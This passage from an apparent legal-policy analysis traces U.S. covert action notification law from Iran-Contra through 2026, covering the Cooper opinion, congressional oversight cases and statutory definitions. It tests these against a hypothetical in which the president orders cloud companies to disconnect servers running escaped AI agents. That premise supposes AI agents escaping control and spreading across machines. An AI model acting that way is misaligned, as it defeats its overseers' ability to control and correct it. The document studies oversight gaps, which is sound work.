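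Press reports exposed the sales in November 1986, ten months after the January finding and sixteen months after the oral approval. At a press conference on 19 November, Reagan claimed a legal right to wait until he believed he could report "with no risk to others". Robert Byrd, the Democratic leader in the Senate, replied that the law allowed a brief delay, which "might be 18 hours, but not 18 months".

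Administration officials told Kurtz that Attorney General Edwin Meese had orally assured the White House it could keep the shipments from Congress. They also said the Justice Department had written no opinion to support him.

### The legal argument for waiting

The written opinion followed four weeks later, on 17 December 1986. It came from the Office of Legal Counsel (OLC), the Justice Department office whose opinions bind the executive branch in practice. In the Justice Department's *The President's Compliance with the "Timely Notification" Requirement of Section 501(b)* (1986), Charles Cooper, the head of the office, reasoned as follows:

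1. The Constitution gives the president "the executive Power", which includes authority to act for the country abroad. Only the Constitution itself can limit this authority, or a law that Congress passes under one of its listed powers. Cooper relied heavily on *United States v. Curtiss-Wright* (1936), in which the Supreme Court called the president the "sole organ" of the federal government in international relations.
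2. Secret diplomacy and intelligence operations are at the centre of that authority. The president also has inherent power to protect American lives overseas.
3. Congress cannot take the authority away indirectly, either by calling its demands "oversight" or by attaching conditions to money.
4. If a statute that touches this authority is ambiguous, lawyers should choose the reading that leaves the president the most discretion, because a stricter reading might make the statute unconstitutional.
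5. "Timely" is ambiguous. Congress also allowed presidents to withhold notice before an operation, and disclosure halfway through can ruin an operation just as disclosure beforehand can. Permission to stay silent at the start would be worth little if it ran out in the middle.
6. Notice is therefore timely if the president gives it once he judges that telling the committees will not interfere with the operation's success. He has "virtually unfettered discretion" to choose the moment.

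In his first footnote, Cooper accepted that the president's legal position after several months of silence was open to dispute. He wrote that he had not tried to analyse the arguments on both sides because of "the urgent time pressures under which this memorandum was prepared", but that none of this altered his conclusion.

The fifth step is persuasive for an operation like Carter's rescue mission, where a leak partway through could have killed soldiers and hostages, but much less so for one that lasts a year. Cooper made the possible delay even longer by allowing a president to treat several related operations as one undertaking and wait until the last is over to report the first.

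His use of *Curtiss-Wright* can also be challenged. Prados and Jimenez-Bacardi (2019) point out in *The Barr/Cheney/Bush Turning Point for CIA Notifications to the Senate* that President Franklin Roosevelt was carrying out a law Congress had passed in that case. The Court did not have to decide what a president may do when Congress has told him to do something else. Cooper knew of this objection and answered that the Court's broad view of presidential power was essential to its ruling.

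Senator William Cohen, the senior Republican on the Senate intelligence committee, raised a simpler objection when Cooper defended the president's exclusive powers before the committee in late 1987. "How are we to know that it's a proper exercise of his exclusive powers", Cohen asked, if nobody had ever told Congress about it? Cooper's opinion did not cover a delay that was "manifestly and indisputably unreasonable", but Congress could apply that limit only to a delay it had discovered.

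McMahon, who had left the CIA by then, told the same committee that he supported a 48-hour deadline in all circumstances. He said the committee had to be a partner in intelligence work, "particularly since it holds the purse strings". His testimony counts against the practical claim that a fixed deadline would put operations at risk, because he had helped run them and had seen what happened without one, though it doesn't answer Cooper's constitutional argument. Stansfield Turner and William Colby, both former CIA directors, disagreed with him and opposed a 48-hour bill in the House.

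In a draft of his testimony, Cooper had also argued that Congress could only want notice so quickly if it meant to interfere, which he called an attempt to "micro-manage" intelligence. The bill's supporters wanted notice largely because it would give Congress a chance to intervene. They believed congressional leaders would have talked Reagan out of the arms sales, and William Webster, whom Reagan had nominated to run the CIA, agreed with Cohen that notice would have prevented the affair. Nobody can prove that, but the shipments went on long enough that the leaders would have had several chances to dissuade him.

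### The 48-hour rule that never became law

On 7 August 1987 Reagan promised Cohen that "in all but the most exceptional circumstances" he would give notice within "two working days" of the start of an operation. That can be twice as long as 48 hours, because if an operation started on a Friday night, he would have until Tuesday. A directive he signed that October required senior officials to review any longer delay every ten days. According to Conner, members of Congress worried that the officials could keep renewing the delay forever.

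Cohen wanted the deadline in a statute. On 15 March 1988 the Senate passed his bill by 71 votes to 19, a large enough margin to override a veto. The House intelligence committee approved a similar bill in May, but the full House never voted on it, and its supporters there lacked the two-thirds majority needed to override a veto.

Cohen then turned to the CIA's funding. In July 1989 the Senate intelligence committee voted unanimously to bar the agency from using its contingency reserve for any operation that the president had not reported in advance. Cohen offered to drop the ban if Bush, a fellow Republican, accepted the 48-hour rule. William Barr, who had succeeded Cooper at the OLC, called the ban unconstitutional, and Defense Secretary Dick Cheney said the president's senior advisers should recommend a veto.

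They settled that October. In a letter to the committee's leaders, Bush wrote that he expected to give prior notice in almost all cases and notice "within a few days" in the rest, and that he would be relying on his constitutional powers if he waited any longer. In return, the committee dropped the 48-hour requirement, as the Los Angeles Times' *White House, Senators Said to Agree on Covert Policy* reported. The threat to cut off funds had secured only a statement of how he himself intended to act. He did not withdraw Cooper's opinion, which Cohen had also asked him to do.

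A year later, on 30 November 1990, Bush pocket-vetoed the next intelligence bill by leaving it unsigned after Congress had adjourned. In his memorandum explaining the decision, Bush (1990) first objected to the bill's definition of covert action, which included any "request" to a foreign government or private citizen to carry one out. He feared that diplomats would need a finding before they could raise certain subjects. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Authorizing Appropriations for Fiscal Year 1991 for the Intelligence Activities* (1991) also treats this as his principal reason, although Prados and Jimenez-Bacardi trace the veto to the quarrel over notice.

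Bush's second objection was about notice. The bill kept the phrase "in a timely fashion", but House and Senate negotiators had explained in an attached statement that it now meant "within a few days". He said this left no exception for his constitutional powers.

The White House fought hard over the wording of a duty that carried no penalty because its lawyers worried that officials could be prosecuted under a different law. In 1989 two of them warned that if a statute set a clear deadline and the president missed it, he and his advisers could be "indicted for conspiring to violate the statute". The same worry appears in a June 1991 letter drafted for Bush's national security adviser, which Rademak (1991), in *Letter to Senator Murkowski on Timely Notice Report Language*, forwarded for signature. The letter mentions the independent counsel law, under which a special prosecutor could investigate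 senior officials. A vague deadline protects officials from prosecution in a way that a fixed one would not, which suggests that a fixed deadline could have some force even if Congress wrote no punishment into it.

The negotiators of the 1991 law again explained that the phrase meant a few days, but this time conceded that they could not stop a president from claiming a constitutional right to wait longer. The Los Angeles Times (1991) called the new language "fuzzier". Bush signed the law on 14 August and wrote that it carried over the existing requirement "without substantive change" and that he would follow his 1989 letters (Bush, 1991).

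In 1991 Congress dropped a clause that had supported Cooper's argument. The 1980 law had required officials to inform the committees only "to the extent consistent with" the constitutional authorities of the two branches, and Cooper had treated this as an acknowledgement of the president's power. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence thought such language could "invite evasion". A lawyer making Cooper's case today would have to rely more on the Constitution itself.

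### Late notice goes to more people

If an operation starts without notice, the president must then report it to both full committees, not just the Gang of Eight. People often miss this because they assume the president can report any very secret operation to the Gang of Eight alone, even after it has started. The rule dates from 1980, and Cooper quoted it in his opinion without disputing who had to be told.

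A president who fears leaks therefore has a reason to call the eight leaders early, since he will have to tell more people if he waits. But he has this reason only if "timely" means something like a few days. If he can wait until disclosure would do no harm, as Cooper argued, the number of people who hear no longer matters to him.

For the most sensitive operations, Cohen's bill would have let the president wait up to 48 hours and then tell only the four party leaders of the House and Senate. Senator Arlen Specter wanted notice within 24 hours. He also wanted to include the leaders of the intelligence committees, because they would understand the operation better. The law that Congress eventually passed provides for notice to more people than either proposal did, but it sets no firm deadline.

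### The cut-off case by the clock

Suppose Congress has extended the covert action rules to AI emergencies inside the United States. In the cut-off case, the president orders cloud companies to disconnect servers running escaped AI agents and decides not to tell anyone in Congress beforehand.

| Time after the order | What happens | What people can still undo |
|---|---|---|
| Hour 0 | The president gives the order orally and an aide writes it down | Everything, with a phone call |
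| Hour 6 | The companies disconnect the servers | The disconnection, but not the hours of lost service |
| Hour 48 | The written finding is due | Most of the disruption, but not any copying of the developer's model |
| A few days | The full committees hear of the order, on Congress's reading of the law | Much the same, and the logs probably still exist |
| When the president judges disclosure harmless | The full committees hear of it, on the OLC's reading | Possibly very little |

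Someone outside the executive branch could change the order itself only in the first six hours, and the president has time to let them. His staff will spend part of the evening calling cloud companies, and calling eight members of Congress as well would not take long. In 1988 Cohen complained that Reagan's officials had trusted the details of the Iran deal to Manucher Ghorbanifar, a middleman of doubtful character, but would not trust four members of Congress. Officials who called the companies but not Congress would be making a similar choice, since they would be trusting whichever engineers were on the night shift.

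At hour 6, how the companies carry out the order affects how much evidence survives. Cutting only the network connection leaves the agents' files and working memory on the machines for investigators to examine, but switching off the power erases the working memory, which is the best record of what the agents were doing at that moment.

By hour 48, the people who write the finding know how the operation turned out. If the cut-off also took down a hospital's appointment system, they can describe the operation so that the outage looks like an accepted risk. The ban on retroactive findings might not stop them, because the president did approve an order in advance. The main protection against this is the aide's note from hour 0, so its level of detail matters a lot.

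After a few days, the committees can still ask for the logs and question engineers who remember the night well. The developer has lost business and perhaps some customers, but it could be running again within the week if someone ordered the companies to reconnect it. Copying the model's weights would be harder to undo. If officials did so on the first night, they can promise to delete the copies, but the developer cannot reliably check that they deleted every one.

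On the OLC's reading, notice may never fall due. Officials could say that disclosure would do harm as long as an escaped agent is running anywhere, and they could hold that position in good faith for a very long time, since a copy might always remain on a server that nobody has searched. Reagan's officials tied notice to the release of hostages, which they did not control, and this condition would be even harder to satisfy. Reviews every ten days would not help much if the same officials reached the same answer each time.

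A president who relied on Cooper's opinion here would have a weaker legal case than Reagan had. Cooper was defending operations abroad, and he accepted that a president may need legislation to control what Americans do in the United States. The developer or a cloud company could make that argument in court if it knew enough about the order to sue.

If notice is delayed ten months, as it was after the January 1986 finding, the cloud companies may have deleted the logs on their normal schedule and rented the servers to other customers. If the emergency was real, this mostly hurts the investigation into how the agents escaped. If it was a pretext to cripple a competitor of a company the president favours, the competitor may be bankrupt by then and its engineers working elsewhere. Congress could pay compensation and investigate the officials responsible, but it could not restore the competitor's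 place in the market.

A 48-hour rule would have given the committees notice while the logs still existed and the developer was still in business. It would not have kept the servers running, because they shut down at hour 6.

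## What the record since 1974 shows

Prompt notice does little good if it is inaccurate or if its recipients cannot act on it. Enough secret operations since 1974 have become public to examine whether and when legislators learned of each one, how accurate their information was, and whether it changed anything.

### Operations that legislators stopped or changed

The first covert action that Congress ended by refusing to pay for it was in Angola. In July 1975, shortly before the country became independent of Portugal, President Ford signed a finding that increased American support for two groups fighting a Soviet-backed rival for control of it. Six committees received notice under the new Hughes-Ryan Amendment. Senator Dick Clark heard one of the briefings, travelled to Africa in August and learned that South Africa's apartheid government was supporting one of the same groups. After press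 reports about the South African role and two more closed sessions with CIA director William Colby, Clark proposed a ban on spending CIA money in Angola on anything except gathering intelligence. Ford signed the ban into law on 9 February 1976.

Notice gave Clark a reason to look into Angola, but he learned the most damaging fact on his own trip. Snider adds in *The Agency and the Hill* that the Senate intelligence committee later drafted a report accusing the CIA of "misinforming and misleading the Congress" about the operation. Clark also had time, because about seven months passed between the finding and the ban.

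In 1983 the Senate committee made President Reagan rewrite a finding on Nicaragua. His administration had been training the Contras since 1981, officially to stop Nicaragua's left-wing Sandinista government from arming rebels in El Salvador. But the Contras plainly wanted to overthrow the Sandinistas, and in December 1982 Congress had forbidden the CIA to support that aim. In July 1983 the House voted to end covert aid to the Contras. The Senate committee had a Republican majority and was friendlier to Reagan, but it refused to vote for more money until he signed a new finding with clearer aims.

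Reagan discussed the text with Barry Goldwater, the committee's chairman, and signed it on 19 September. The administration agreed that CIA personnel would stay out of the fighting and provide aid through citizens of other countries. Congress then capped the year's spending at $24 million and barred the agency from using its contingency reserve to exceed that limit.

The committee's objection to a 1988 finding on Panama had a less certain effect. Reagan had already signed two findings aimed at Manuel Noriega, the country's military ruler, and the committee had supported both. This third finding authorised the CIA to work with discontented Panamanian officers to remove him, by force if necessary. It prohibited help with an assassination but acknowledged that Noriega might die. The committee voted 13 to 1 to ask Reagan to withdraw it.

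Administration officials thought the committee was overreacting, but they promised to warn Noriega if they learned that the CIA's partners planned to kill him. They also increased the non-lethal aid that the committee had already accepted. President George H. W. Bush withdrew the promise the next year, and the committee said it had never meant to require such warnings.

In October 1989 a group of Panamanian officers tried to overthrow Noriega and failed. Bush's national security adviser, Brent Scowcroft, said on television that the Senate intelligence committee's worries about assassination and its funding cuts had held the administration back. David Boren, the committee's chairman, answered that it had provided "all the money and authority" the administration had sought. It is hard to tell from this quarrel how much the committee had affected what the administration did. Legislators who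 remember it may worry that if they object to an operation, a president will blame them for whatever goes wrong.

The committees have also used what they knew to get more information. In 1979 President Carter reported a finding on Nicaragua but refused follow-up briefings under what officials called a "presidential embargo". Edward Boland, who chaired the House committee, sent the CIA's director a furious letter, and the White House lifted the embargo. In 1984 a Senate committee employee went to Pakistan to find out whether weapons meant for Afghan rebels were disappearing on the way. CIA officers objected strenuously but eventually let him trace the supply line.

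Snider concludes that most administrations back down if a committee still opposes an operation after debate. He writes that this has not happened very often, but often enough for presidents to take the committees seriously. If an operation goes wrong in public, a president wants to have had Congress's support, and if it lasts more than a year, he needs the committees to keep funding it. Snider was the Senate committee's general counsel before joining the CIA, so he may be inclined to see the committees as effective, but Angola and Nicaragua support his conclusion.

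Legislators can also receive notice and apparently do nothing with it. Before the attacks of 11 September 2001, the CIA made several plans to capture or kill Osama bin Laden, and most of the notices seem to have gone to the Gang of Eight. Snider found no indication in the 9/11 Commission's report that either committee questioned the aims of these operations or how the agency would carry them out. The leaders who received notice may have agreed with the plans.

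### The mining of Nicaragua's harbours

The Senate committee's September 1983 success lasted only a few months. Early in 1984, with the $24 million running out, the Reagan administration told the CIA to step up its attacks on the Sandinistas, and the agency mined several Nicaraguan harbours. Prados and Jimenez-Bacardi write that CIA officers led the attacks on the harbours, although the finding had indicated that no Americans would take part.

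Barry Goldwater, the chairman of the Senate intelligence committee, learned from the Wall Street Journal on 6 April 1984 that the CIA was mining Nicaragua's harbours. He wrote to William Casey, the CIA's director, that he was "pissed off" and that this was "no way to run a railroad". On 10 April, the Senate condemned the mining by 84 votes to 12. Casey pointed out that he had mentioned it in two committee hearings and had briefed one member separately. The committee's vice chairman, Daniel Moynihan, announced his resignation from the post in protest and returned only after Casey apologised.

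Casey could therefore claim that he had told the committee, while its leaders insisted they had not known. Most members saw the mining as virtually an act of war and thought he should have drawn attention to it. The same thing could happen in the cut-off case if officials mention in a list of technical steps that they will "preserve the contents of the servers". A tired leader may not realise this means the government is about to acquire a copy of the developer's model.

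Casey and Goldwater signed an agreement on 6 June 1984 to prevent a repeat. The CIA would attach a "scope paper" to each finding, setting out the specific activities it planned and the risks and expected gains of each. It would also tell the committee about new activities under an old finding if they were politically sensitive or the president had approved them. It would do so "as soon as practicable and prior to implementation of the actual activity".

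In June 1986 the committee's new leaders reviewed the agreement with Casey. They all agreed that it seemed to be working well, and they added a duty to report any "substantial nonroutine support". At the time, the administration was hiding the Iran arms sales from the committee. It was also hiding that National Security Council staff had organised weapons for the Contras through private donors and other governments. Congress had cut off aid to the Contras in October 1984, partly because of the mining.

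Legislators suspected that the Contras were receiving military supplies because they were fighting too well to be without them. Both intelligence committees repeatedly asked whether the United States was responsible, and officials repeatedly denied it. Several of the CIA officers who briefed the committees on Central America knew something about the supply operation. According to Snider, they tried to avoid learning more, and a court later found that some of their answers to Congress had been false or misleading.

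The 1984 agreement improved the CIA's reporting on findings, but it did not cover an operation that White House staff ran without a finding. A law on AI emergencies would have a similar gap if it applied only to intelligence agencies, because a White House aide could call the cloud companies as easily as a CIA officer could.

### The CIA interrogation programme

The CIA began waterboarding a captured suspect, Abu Zubaydah, in August 2002. The Senate committee's 2014 study found that the agency first described its harsh interrogation techniques to the committee's two leaders in September 2002, after it had used them. Bob Graham, the chairman, asked for more information. The agency did not provide it, and its officials noted among themselves that he would leave the committee in January.

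The other members of the committee waited four years for their first briefing, which came on 6 September 2006, the day President Bush told the public about the programme. By then 117 of its 119 known detainees had entered CIA custody. The study also found that the agency gave inaccurate information to the leaders before that date and to the full committee after it, including about which techniques it used and whether they worked.

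Once the programme was public, Congress tried to change it. In early 2008 it passed a bill restricting CIA interrogators to the techniques in the Army's field manual, but Bush vetoed it. President Obama imposed the restriction by executive order in January 2009, and Congress made it law in 2015, thirteen years after the first briefing.

The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Committee Study of the Central Intelligence Agency's Detention and Interrogation Program* (2014) is the most detailed account of how the CIA informed Congress about any covert programme. Dianne Feinstein, who chaired the committee, writes in the foreword that a small staff went through more than six million pages of CIA records. They did not interview any CIA officials, because the Justice Department was conducting a criminal investigation and the agency would not make its employees appear. The staff relied instead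 on earlier interviews by the CIA's inspector general and on past testimony.

Republicans on the committee attacked the study's conclusions. MPR News' *Report says CIA misled Senate, White House on interrogation program* (2014) reported that they quoted the view of John Brennan, later the CIA's director, that the study was "not objective" and a "prosecutor's brief". Their dissent ran to more than 100 pages, according to Fortune (2014), which also reported that current and former intelligence officials credited the interrogation programme with much of the information used against al-Qaeda's leaders.

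The CIA said its reply to the committee agreed with some of the findings and disagreed with others. The agency admitted mistakes but denied that it had systematically and intentionally misled anyone. The National Security Archive's *Torture Report Finally Released* (2014) described the study as showing that the agency had lied to Congress, the president and itself about the programme's effectiveness.

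The dispute is mostly about what CIA officials intended and whether the techniques worked, so it doesn't call the dates of the briefings into question. Even on effectiveness, the critics were helped by the agency's response to the finding that it had never done its own comprehensive analysis of whether the techniques worked. Micah Zenko, of the Council on Foreign Relations, called that response a disturbing acknowledgement. If the CIA had not done the analysis, it had little basis for its assurances to legislators, even if its officers sincerely believed them.

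### The NSA's warrantless surveillance

In October 2001 President Bush authorised the National Security Agency (NSA) to collect certain international calls and emails of people in the United States without court approval. The programme gathered intelligence, so it was not a covert action. The White House restricted knowledge of it even more tightly than the Gang of Eight procedure would have.

Officials first briefed the Gang of Four, the leaders of the two intelligence committees, on 25 October 2001. They later briefed the successors of those four and, occasionally, the party leaders. The inspectors general of five agencies reviewed the programme in 2009 and counted 17 briefings for members of Congress before the New York Times revealed the programme in December 2005. Michael Hayden, who ran the NSA for most of that time, told the inspectors general that no member had ever suggested stopping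 it, although at least one had put his concerns in writing.

In March 2004 the Justice Department's leaders refused to certify that the whole programme was legal, and the White House called in the leaders of Congress and the intelligence committees. Alberto Gonzales, then the White House counsel, later testified that the members of Congress had agreed the programme should continue. Several Democrats who were in the room denied it. The two sides had no agreed minutes, so nobody can now establish what the members said. This matters because the White House could cite the meeting as support, even though those Democrats said they had given none.

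Four years of briefings produced no visible change to the programme. After the New York Times story, the administration placed the surveillance under court supervision in January 2007, and Congress passed laws in 2007 and 2008 that allowed much of it to continue. Some of the leaders who kept quiet may therefore have thought the programme was justified, as a majority in Congress apparently did later.

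### The programme that Leon Panetta ended

On 23 June 2009 Leon Panetta, who had been the CIA's director for four months, learned of a secret counterterrorism programme that the agency had never reported to Congress. He cancelled it and told both intelligence committees the next day. News reports described it as a plan, begun in 2001, to send small teams to kill or capture al-Qaeda leaders. The New York Times reported that Vice President Cheney had directed the agency to keep it from Congress.

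Officials who defended not telling Congress said the program had never gone beyond planning and some training, so there was no operation to report. Democrats on the House committee disagreed and opened an investigation. They had a good argument, because the law requires agencies to report "significant anticipated" activities as well as current ones, and training teams to kill people abroad seems to qualify. Still, the officials' reasoning went unchallenged for nearly eight years because nobody outside the executive branch knew about the program.

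The government could prepare for an AI emergency in the same way. Suppose an agency spends five years building a tool that can shut down commercial data centres remotely. If its lawyers decide that a tool is not an operation until somebody uses it, the committees might first hear about it on the night of the cut-off case, when they would have no time to ask whether it works or what else it could do.

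### How presidents treated the eight in 2025 and 2026

The most recent evidence comes from President Trump's military operations against Iran and Venezuela. The United States acknowledged them once they had started, so the covert action law did not apply, as the law professor Michael Glennon told Jacobson (2026) about the Venezuela raid. A different law, the War Powers Resolution of 1973, requires the president to consult Congress "in every possible instance" before sending forces into hostilities. The operations therefore show how the administration treats the eight leaders when it wants to keep a secret, but not whether it obeys the covert action law.

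In June 2025 the administration told Republicans but not Democrats about the coming attack on Iran's nuclear sites, according to Jacobson. The White House said at the time that it had also called Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, shortly beforehand, so it may not have left Democrats out completely. If only one party hears a secret, no one who hears it has a political reason to question it.

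The administration told none of the eight in advance about the raid on Venezuela of 3 January 2026. More than 150 aircraft and the Army's Delta Force took part in capturing Maduro. Marco Rubio, the Secretary of State, said that officials called members of Congress "immediately after". He described the raid as a "trigger-based mission" that advance notice would have endangered, according to Scripps News' *Democrats slam Trump for not notifying Congress before Maduro raid* (2026). Trump said more generally that he worried legislators would leak the plan.

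Rubio's explanation accounts for not telling leaders the hour of a mission that depends on the right conditions, but officials can still tell them that the plan exists and what would set it off. Scripps News notes that the Obama administration briefed the eight leaders on the events leading up to the 2011 raid that killed bin Laden, which was also dangerous and secret. In the cut-off case, a president who had watched the AI agents spread for two days could tell the leaders that he would disconnect the servers if the agents reached a certain number of machines.

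In November 2025, as the Senate considered a resolution to prohibit hostilities against Venezuela, some legislators received assurances that later looked false. *Measuring Congressional Sentiment Toward the Maduro Strike* (Hulme, Irajpanah and Kenealy 2026) describes a classified briefing at which Secretary of State Marco Rubio and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth indicated that the administration was not preparing to attack Venezuela directly and lacked a proper legal argument for doing so. These assurances reportedly helped keep wavering Republicans from supporting the resolution, which failed.

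Two months later the administration defended the raid as a law enforcement operation, because American prosecutors had charged Maduro with drug crimes. Several legislators accused officials of lying to them in November. Plans can change in two months, and the public record does not prove that Rubio and Hegseth knew then that a raid was coming. But the administration began the raid without correcting the impression it had given.

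Congress had more effect when it acted in public. On 8 January five Republican senators joined all the Democrats to advance a resolution to withdraw American forces from hostilities in Venezuela. Trump was reportedly furious and put pressure on them, although he could have vetoed the measure. Two of the five changed their minds, and Vice President Vance cast the tie-breaking vote that blocked it on 14 January. Hulme and colleagues infer from this that Trump cares about formal votes in Congress, even ones that would not bind him. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Capture of Venezuela's Nicolás Maduro* (2026) lists four earlier resolutions, two in each chamber, that also failed to pass.

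The administration handled its next major attack differently. Rubio briefed the eight leaders on 24 February 2026, and Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, said the briefing covered a possible strike in detail. Before the United States and Israel struck Iran on 28 February, Rubio called all eight and reached seven, according to the White House press secretary. Both accounts, reported by Mint, come from people who supported the attack. If they are accurate, the leaders had four days to object, far longer than they would have in the cut-off case. No public evidence shows that an objection changed the plan.

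The three operations took place within nine months under one president, and the leaders got anywhere from several days' notice to none. The covert action law sets clearer rules than the War Powers Resolution about whom to tell and how. But the president still decides when to start the process, and nobody outside the executive branch could have known beforehand that a notice was missing.

### The cases side by side

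| Case | Who learned of it, and when | Accuracy | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angola, 1975–76 | Six committees, around the time of the finding | Incomplete | Congress cut off the money |
| New Nicaragua finding, 1983 | Both committees, before more money | Wrong about the role of Americans | Reagan rewrote the finding and Congress capped spending |
| Harbour mining, 1984 | The Senate committee, in passing | Too vague for its leaders to notice | The Casey-Goldwater agreement, then an end to funding |
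| Secret supplies to the Contras, 1984–86 | Nobody in Congress | Officials denied the operation | Nothing until it became public |
| Noriega finding, 1988 | The Senate committee, in time to object | No known complaint | A promise that Bush later cancelled |
| Interrogation, 2002–09 | Two Senate leaders after it began, the full committee after four years | Inaccurate, though the CIA denies intent | Little until it became public |
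| NSA surveillance, 2001–05 | Four committee leaders within weeks, a few others later | Participants disagree about what was said | Nothing visible until it became public |
| Panetta's disclosure, 2009 | Both committees, after nearly eight years | No earlier notice to assess | Panetta had already ended the programme |
| Iran strikes, June 2025 | Mainly Republicans, beforehand | Unknown | Nothing known |
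| Venezuela raid, January 2026 | The eight, after it began | Earlier assurances looked false | A Senate resolution narrowly failed |
| Iran strikes, February 2026 | Seven of the eight, beforehand | Unknown | Nothing known |

Nobody can calculate a success rate from this table. The public usually hears of a secret operation because it failed or someone was angry enough to talk. When a committee persuades a president to drop a plan, the success stays classified because describing it would reveal the plan. Snider's history includes several successes, partly because he could use CIA records, but it ends in 2004.

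The fear of objections may also have stopped some operations before anyone proposed them. Snider writes that the CIA tries to shape its proposals to avoid the committees' likely concerns. If he is right, having to notify the committees affects some plans before a finding exists. When CIA officers drop a plan because they expect a committee member to object, there is no letter or vote for historians to count.

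The missing evidence could also make the system look better than it is. An operation that officials never reported and that never leaked is as invisible as one that a committee stopped. Without Panetta's disclosure, the programme he ended might still be unknown.

In Angola and Nicaragua, the two clearest successes, a committee or a whole chamber had months to act, and the president needed more money from Congress. An order to disconnect servers overnight would give legislators neither advantage. The eight leaders would have to rely on objecting privately, and a successful private objection is the kind of event the public record would miss. Congressman Pete Hoekstra claimed that he once changed President Bush's mind by complaining, but such successes may be common or very rare.

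## Why the covert action law does not reach secret moves against AI companies at home

The covert action law defines covert action in a way that excludes orders against AI companies inside the United States. The law therefore does not require the president to tell anyone in Congress about such an order, and congressional leaders cannot object to an order they have not heard about.

### What counts as a covert action

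Under the U.S. Code, a covert action must be intended to have an effect abroad, and the government's role must be hidden. The definition doesn't mention where the officers work or who owns the target, so a CIA officer in Virginia who wrecks a foreign server is conducting a covert action.

The statute then excludes four groups of activities:

- Operations whose primary purpose is to gather intelligence, along with traditional counterintelligence, keeping government programmes secure, and administration. Secretly copying a foreign company's model weights to study them needs no finding, but corrupting the same weights does.
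- Traditional diplomatic or military activities, and routine support for them. An air strike on a data centre during a war is an obvious example.
- Traditional law enforcement by federal agencies, and routine support for it. The FBI can help foreign police seize a criminal group's servers without a finding.
- Routine support for the open work of other American agencies abroad, such as supplying an embassy with secure phones.

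The statute does not define "traditional" or "routine". In 1990 the Senate intelligence committee gave examples, which the Congressional Research Service quotes. The committee considered it routine to supply maps and false documents for a military operation that the government will later acknowledge, or to rent a building from an owner who doesn't know the purpose, but not to secretly recruit foreigners to help. On this view, paying a technician at a foreign data centre to let American soldiers in would require a finding.

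The Pentagon labels much of this work "operational preparation of the environment", which it treats as a traditional military activity. The House intelligence committee complained in 2009 that overuse of the term had made the distinction between military and intelligence activities "all but meaningless".

The ban on influencing American politics and media applies only to covert actions, so it does not protect people at home from an operation with no foreign aim. It does stop the CIA from, say, planting a false story in a foreign newspaper so that American papers will repeat it.

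More importantly, a finding cannot authorise an action that breaks a statute. The National Security Act denies the CIA any "police, subpoena, or law enforcement powers or internal security functions", so a president could not use a finding to send CIA officers to seize servers in Virginia.

### The three cases and two harder ones

| Case | Does the government want an effect abroad? | Does it hide its role? | Does the president need a finding? |
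|---|---|---|---|
| Sabotage of a foreign data centre running stolen weights | Yes | Yes | Yes, unless the military does it |
| Cutting off escaped agents in American clouds | No, or only incidentally | Yes, at least that night | No |
| The same order as a pretext | No | Yes | No |
| Sabotage of an American company's data centre overseas | It depends on the motive | Yes | Probably, if the motive is foreign |
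| A domestic shutdown meant to affect users abroad | Yes | It depends on the president | Probably, if he hides his role |

The ban on influencing American politics seems meant for situations like the pretext case, but it doesn't apply because the order is not a covert action. Even if it did apply, crippling a favoured company's competitor is a commercial aim, so someone would have to show that the president also wanted to change policy, public opinion or the media.

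In the first of the harder cases, an American developer runs its model in a building it owns in Norway. If the CIA secretly disables the building to stop a foreign army from using the model, the president needs a finding. If his aim is instead to bankrupt the developer, the intended effect is in the United States, and his lawyers could argue that he needs no finding and doesn't have to tell Congress, even though this motive is worse.

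A finding might not be enough anyway, because the Supreme Court recognised in *Reid v. Covert* (1957) that the Constitution protects American citizens from their own government overseas. It is less settled how far this protection covers a company's servers.

A domestic shutdown can fit the definition of covert action. Suppose a foreign defence ministry plans its operations with a model that runs in Virginia, and the president has the cloud company cut the ministry off and blame a technical fault. The government acts only within the United States, but its aim is foreign and its role is hidden. The president's lawyers might argue that the shutdown falls under the law's exceptions for administrative or law enforcement activities. He could also avoid the question by admitting that he gave the order.

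### The military route

In the data-centre case, the president could also avoid the finding by giving the job to the armed forces. When Congress wrote the exclusion for traditional military activities in 1991, the negotiators explained that it covered work under a military commander, connected to actual or expected hostilities, in which the government would acknowledge the overall American role, so secret sabotage in peacetime would not have qualified.

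Congress changed this for cyber operations in 2018. Section 394 of Title 10, the part of the U.S. Code on the armed forces, now treats a clandestine military cyber operation as a traditional military activity, even if there are no hostilities and the government never admits its role. The negotiators' reason, quoted by the Congressional Research Service, was that doubts about the covert action law had limited the Pentagon to cyber operations it could conduct openly.

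The operation still has to serve one of the purposes the statute lists, such as defending against malicious cyber activity directed at the United States. A president could probably argue that running stolen weights is part of such activity.

Section 395 requires the Secretary of Defense to report a "sensitive military cyber operation" in writing no later than 48 hours after it occurs. Senator Cohen tried and failed to get a fixed deadline of this kind for covert actions. But the section covers only operations that carry certain risks, such as retaliation or damage to bystanders, and it does not guarantee any notice beforehand.

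The notice also goes to different people, the Armed Services and Appropriations committees of both chambers. A few of their members sit on the intelligence committees, but the Gang of Eight as a group has no right to the notice. The eight leaders should hear in advance if the CIA disables the data centre's cooling system, but they may hear from a colleague two days later, or not at all, if the military does it with the same code.

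None of this gives the military a general power to shut down servers at home. Section 394 covers operations "when appropriately authorized", so the authority has to come from elsewhere. The Posse Comitatus Act of 1878 forbids using the Army to enforce the law unless the Constitution or Congress expressly allows it, and later law extends similar limits to the other services.

### What the gap means

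The covert action law doesn't forbid a secret domestic order, but it doesn't authorise one either, because a finding directs government agencies and gives them no power over private companies. If the president signed a finding in the cut-off case, the cloud companies would have no more duty to obey him than before.

Because of this gap, no finding is required, so nobody has to write down why the operation is necessary, wait for a signature before spending money, or tell the eight leaders. A separate law still requires intelligence agencies to keep the intelligence committees informed of their activities, so the committees might learn about part of the operation. For example, the NSA should report its work if it traced the escaped agents, but this duty would not cover a Commerce Department order to a cloud company.

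The president would need some other source of power, as *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952) established. In April 1952 President Truman ordered the government to take over most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War. He reported the seizure to Congress the next morning, and Congress did nothing. In June the Supreme Court ruled six to three that he had acted without legal authority, which notifying Congress had not given him.

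Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion in that case has become the usual guide to the limits of presidential power. Under it, a president's power is greatest when Congress has authorised what he does, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and weakest when he goes against its wishes. Truman's position was weak because Congress had considered letting presidents seize factories in labour disputes and decided against it.

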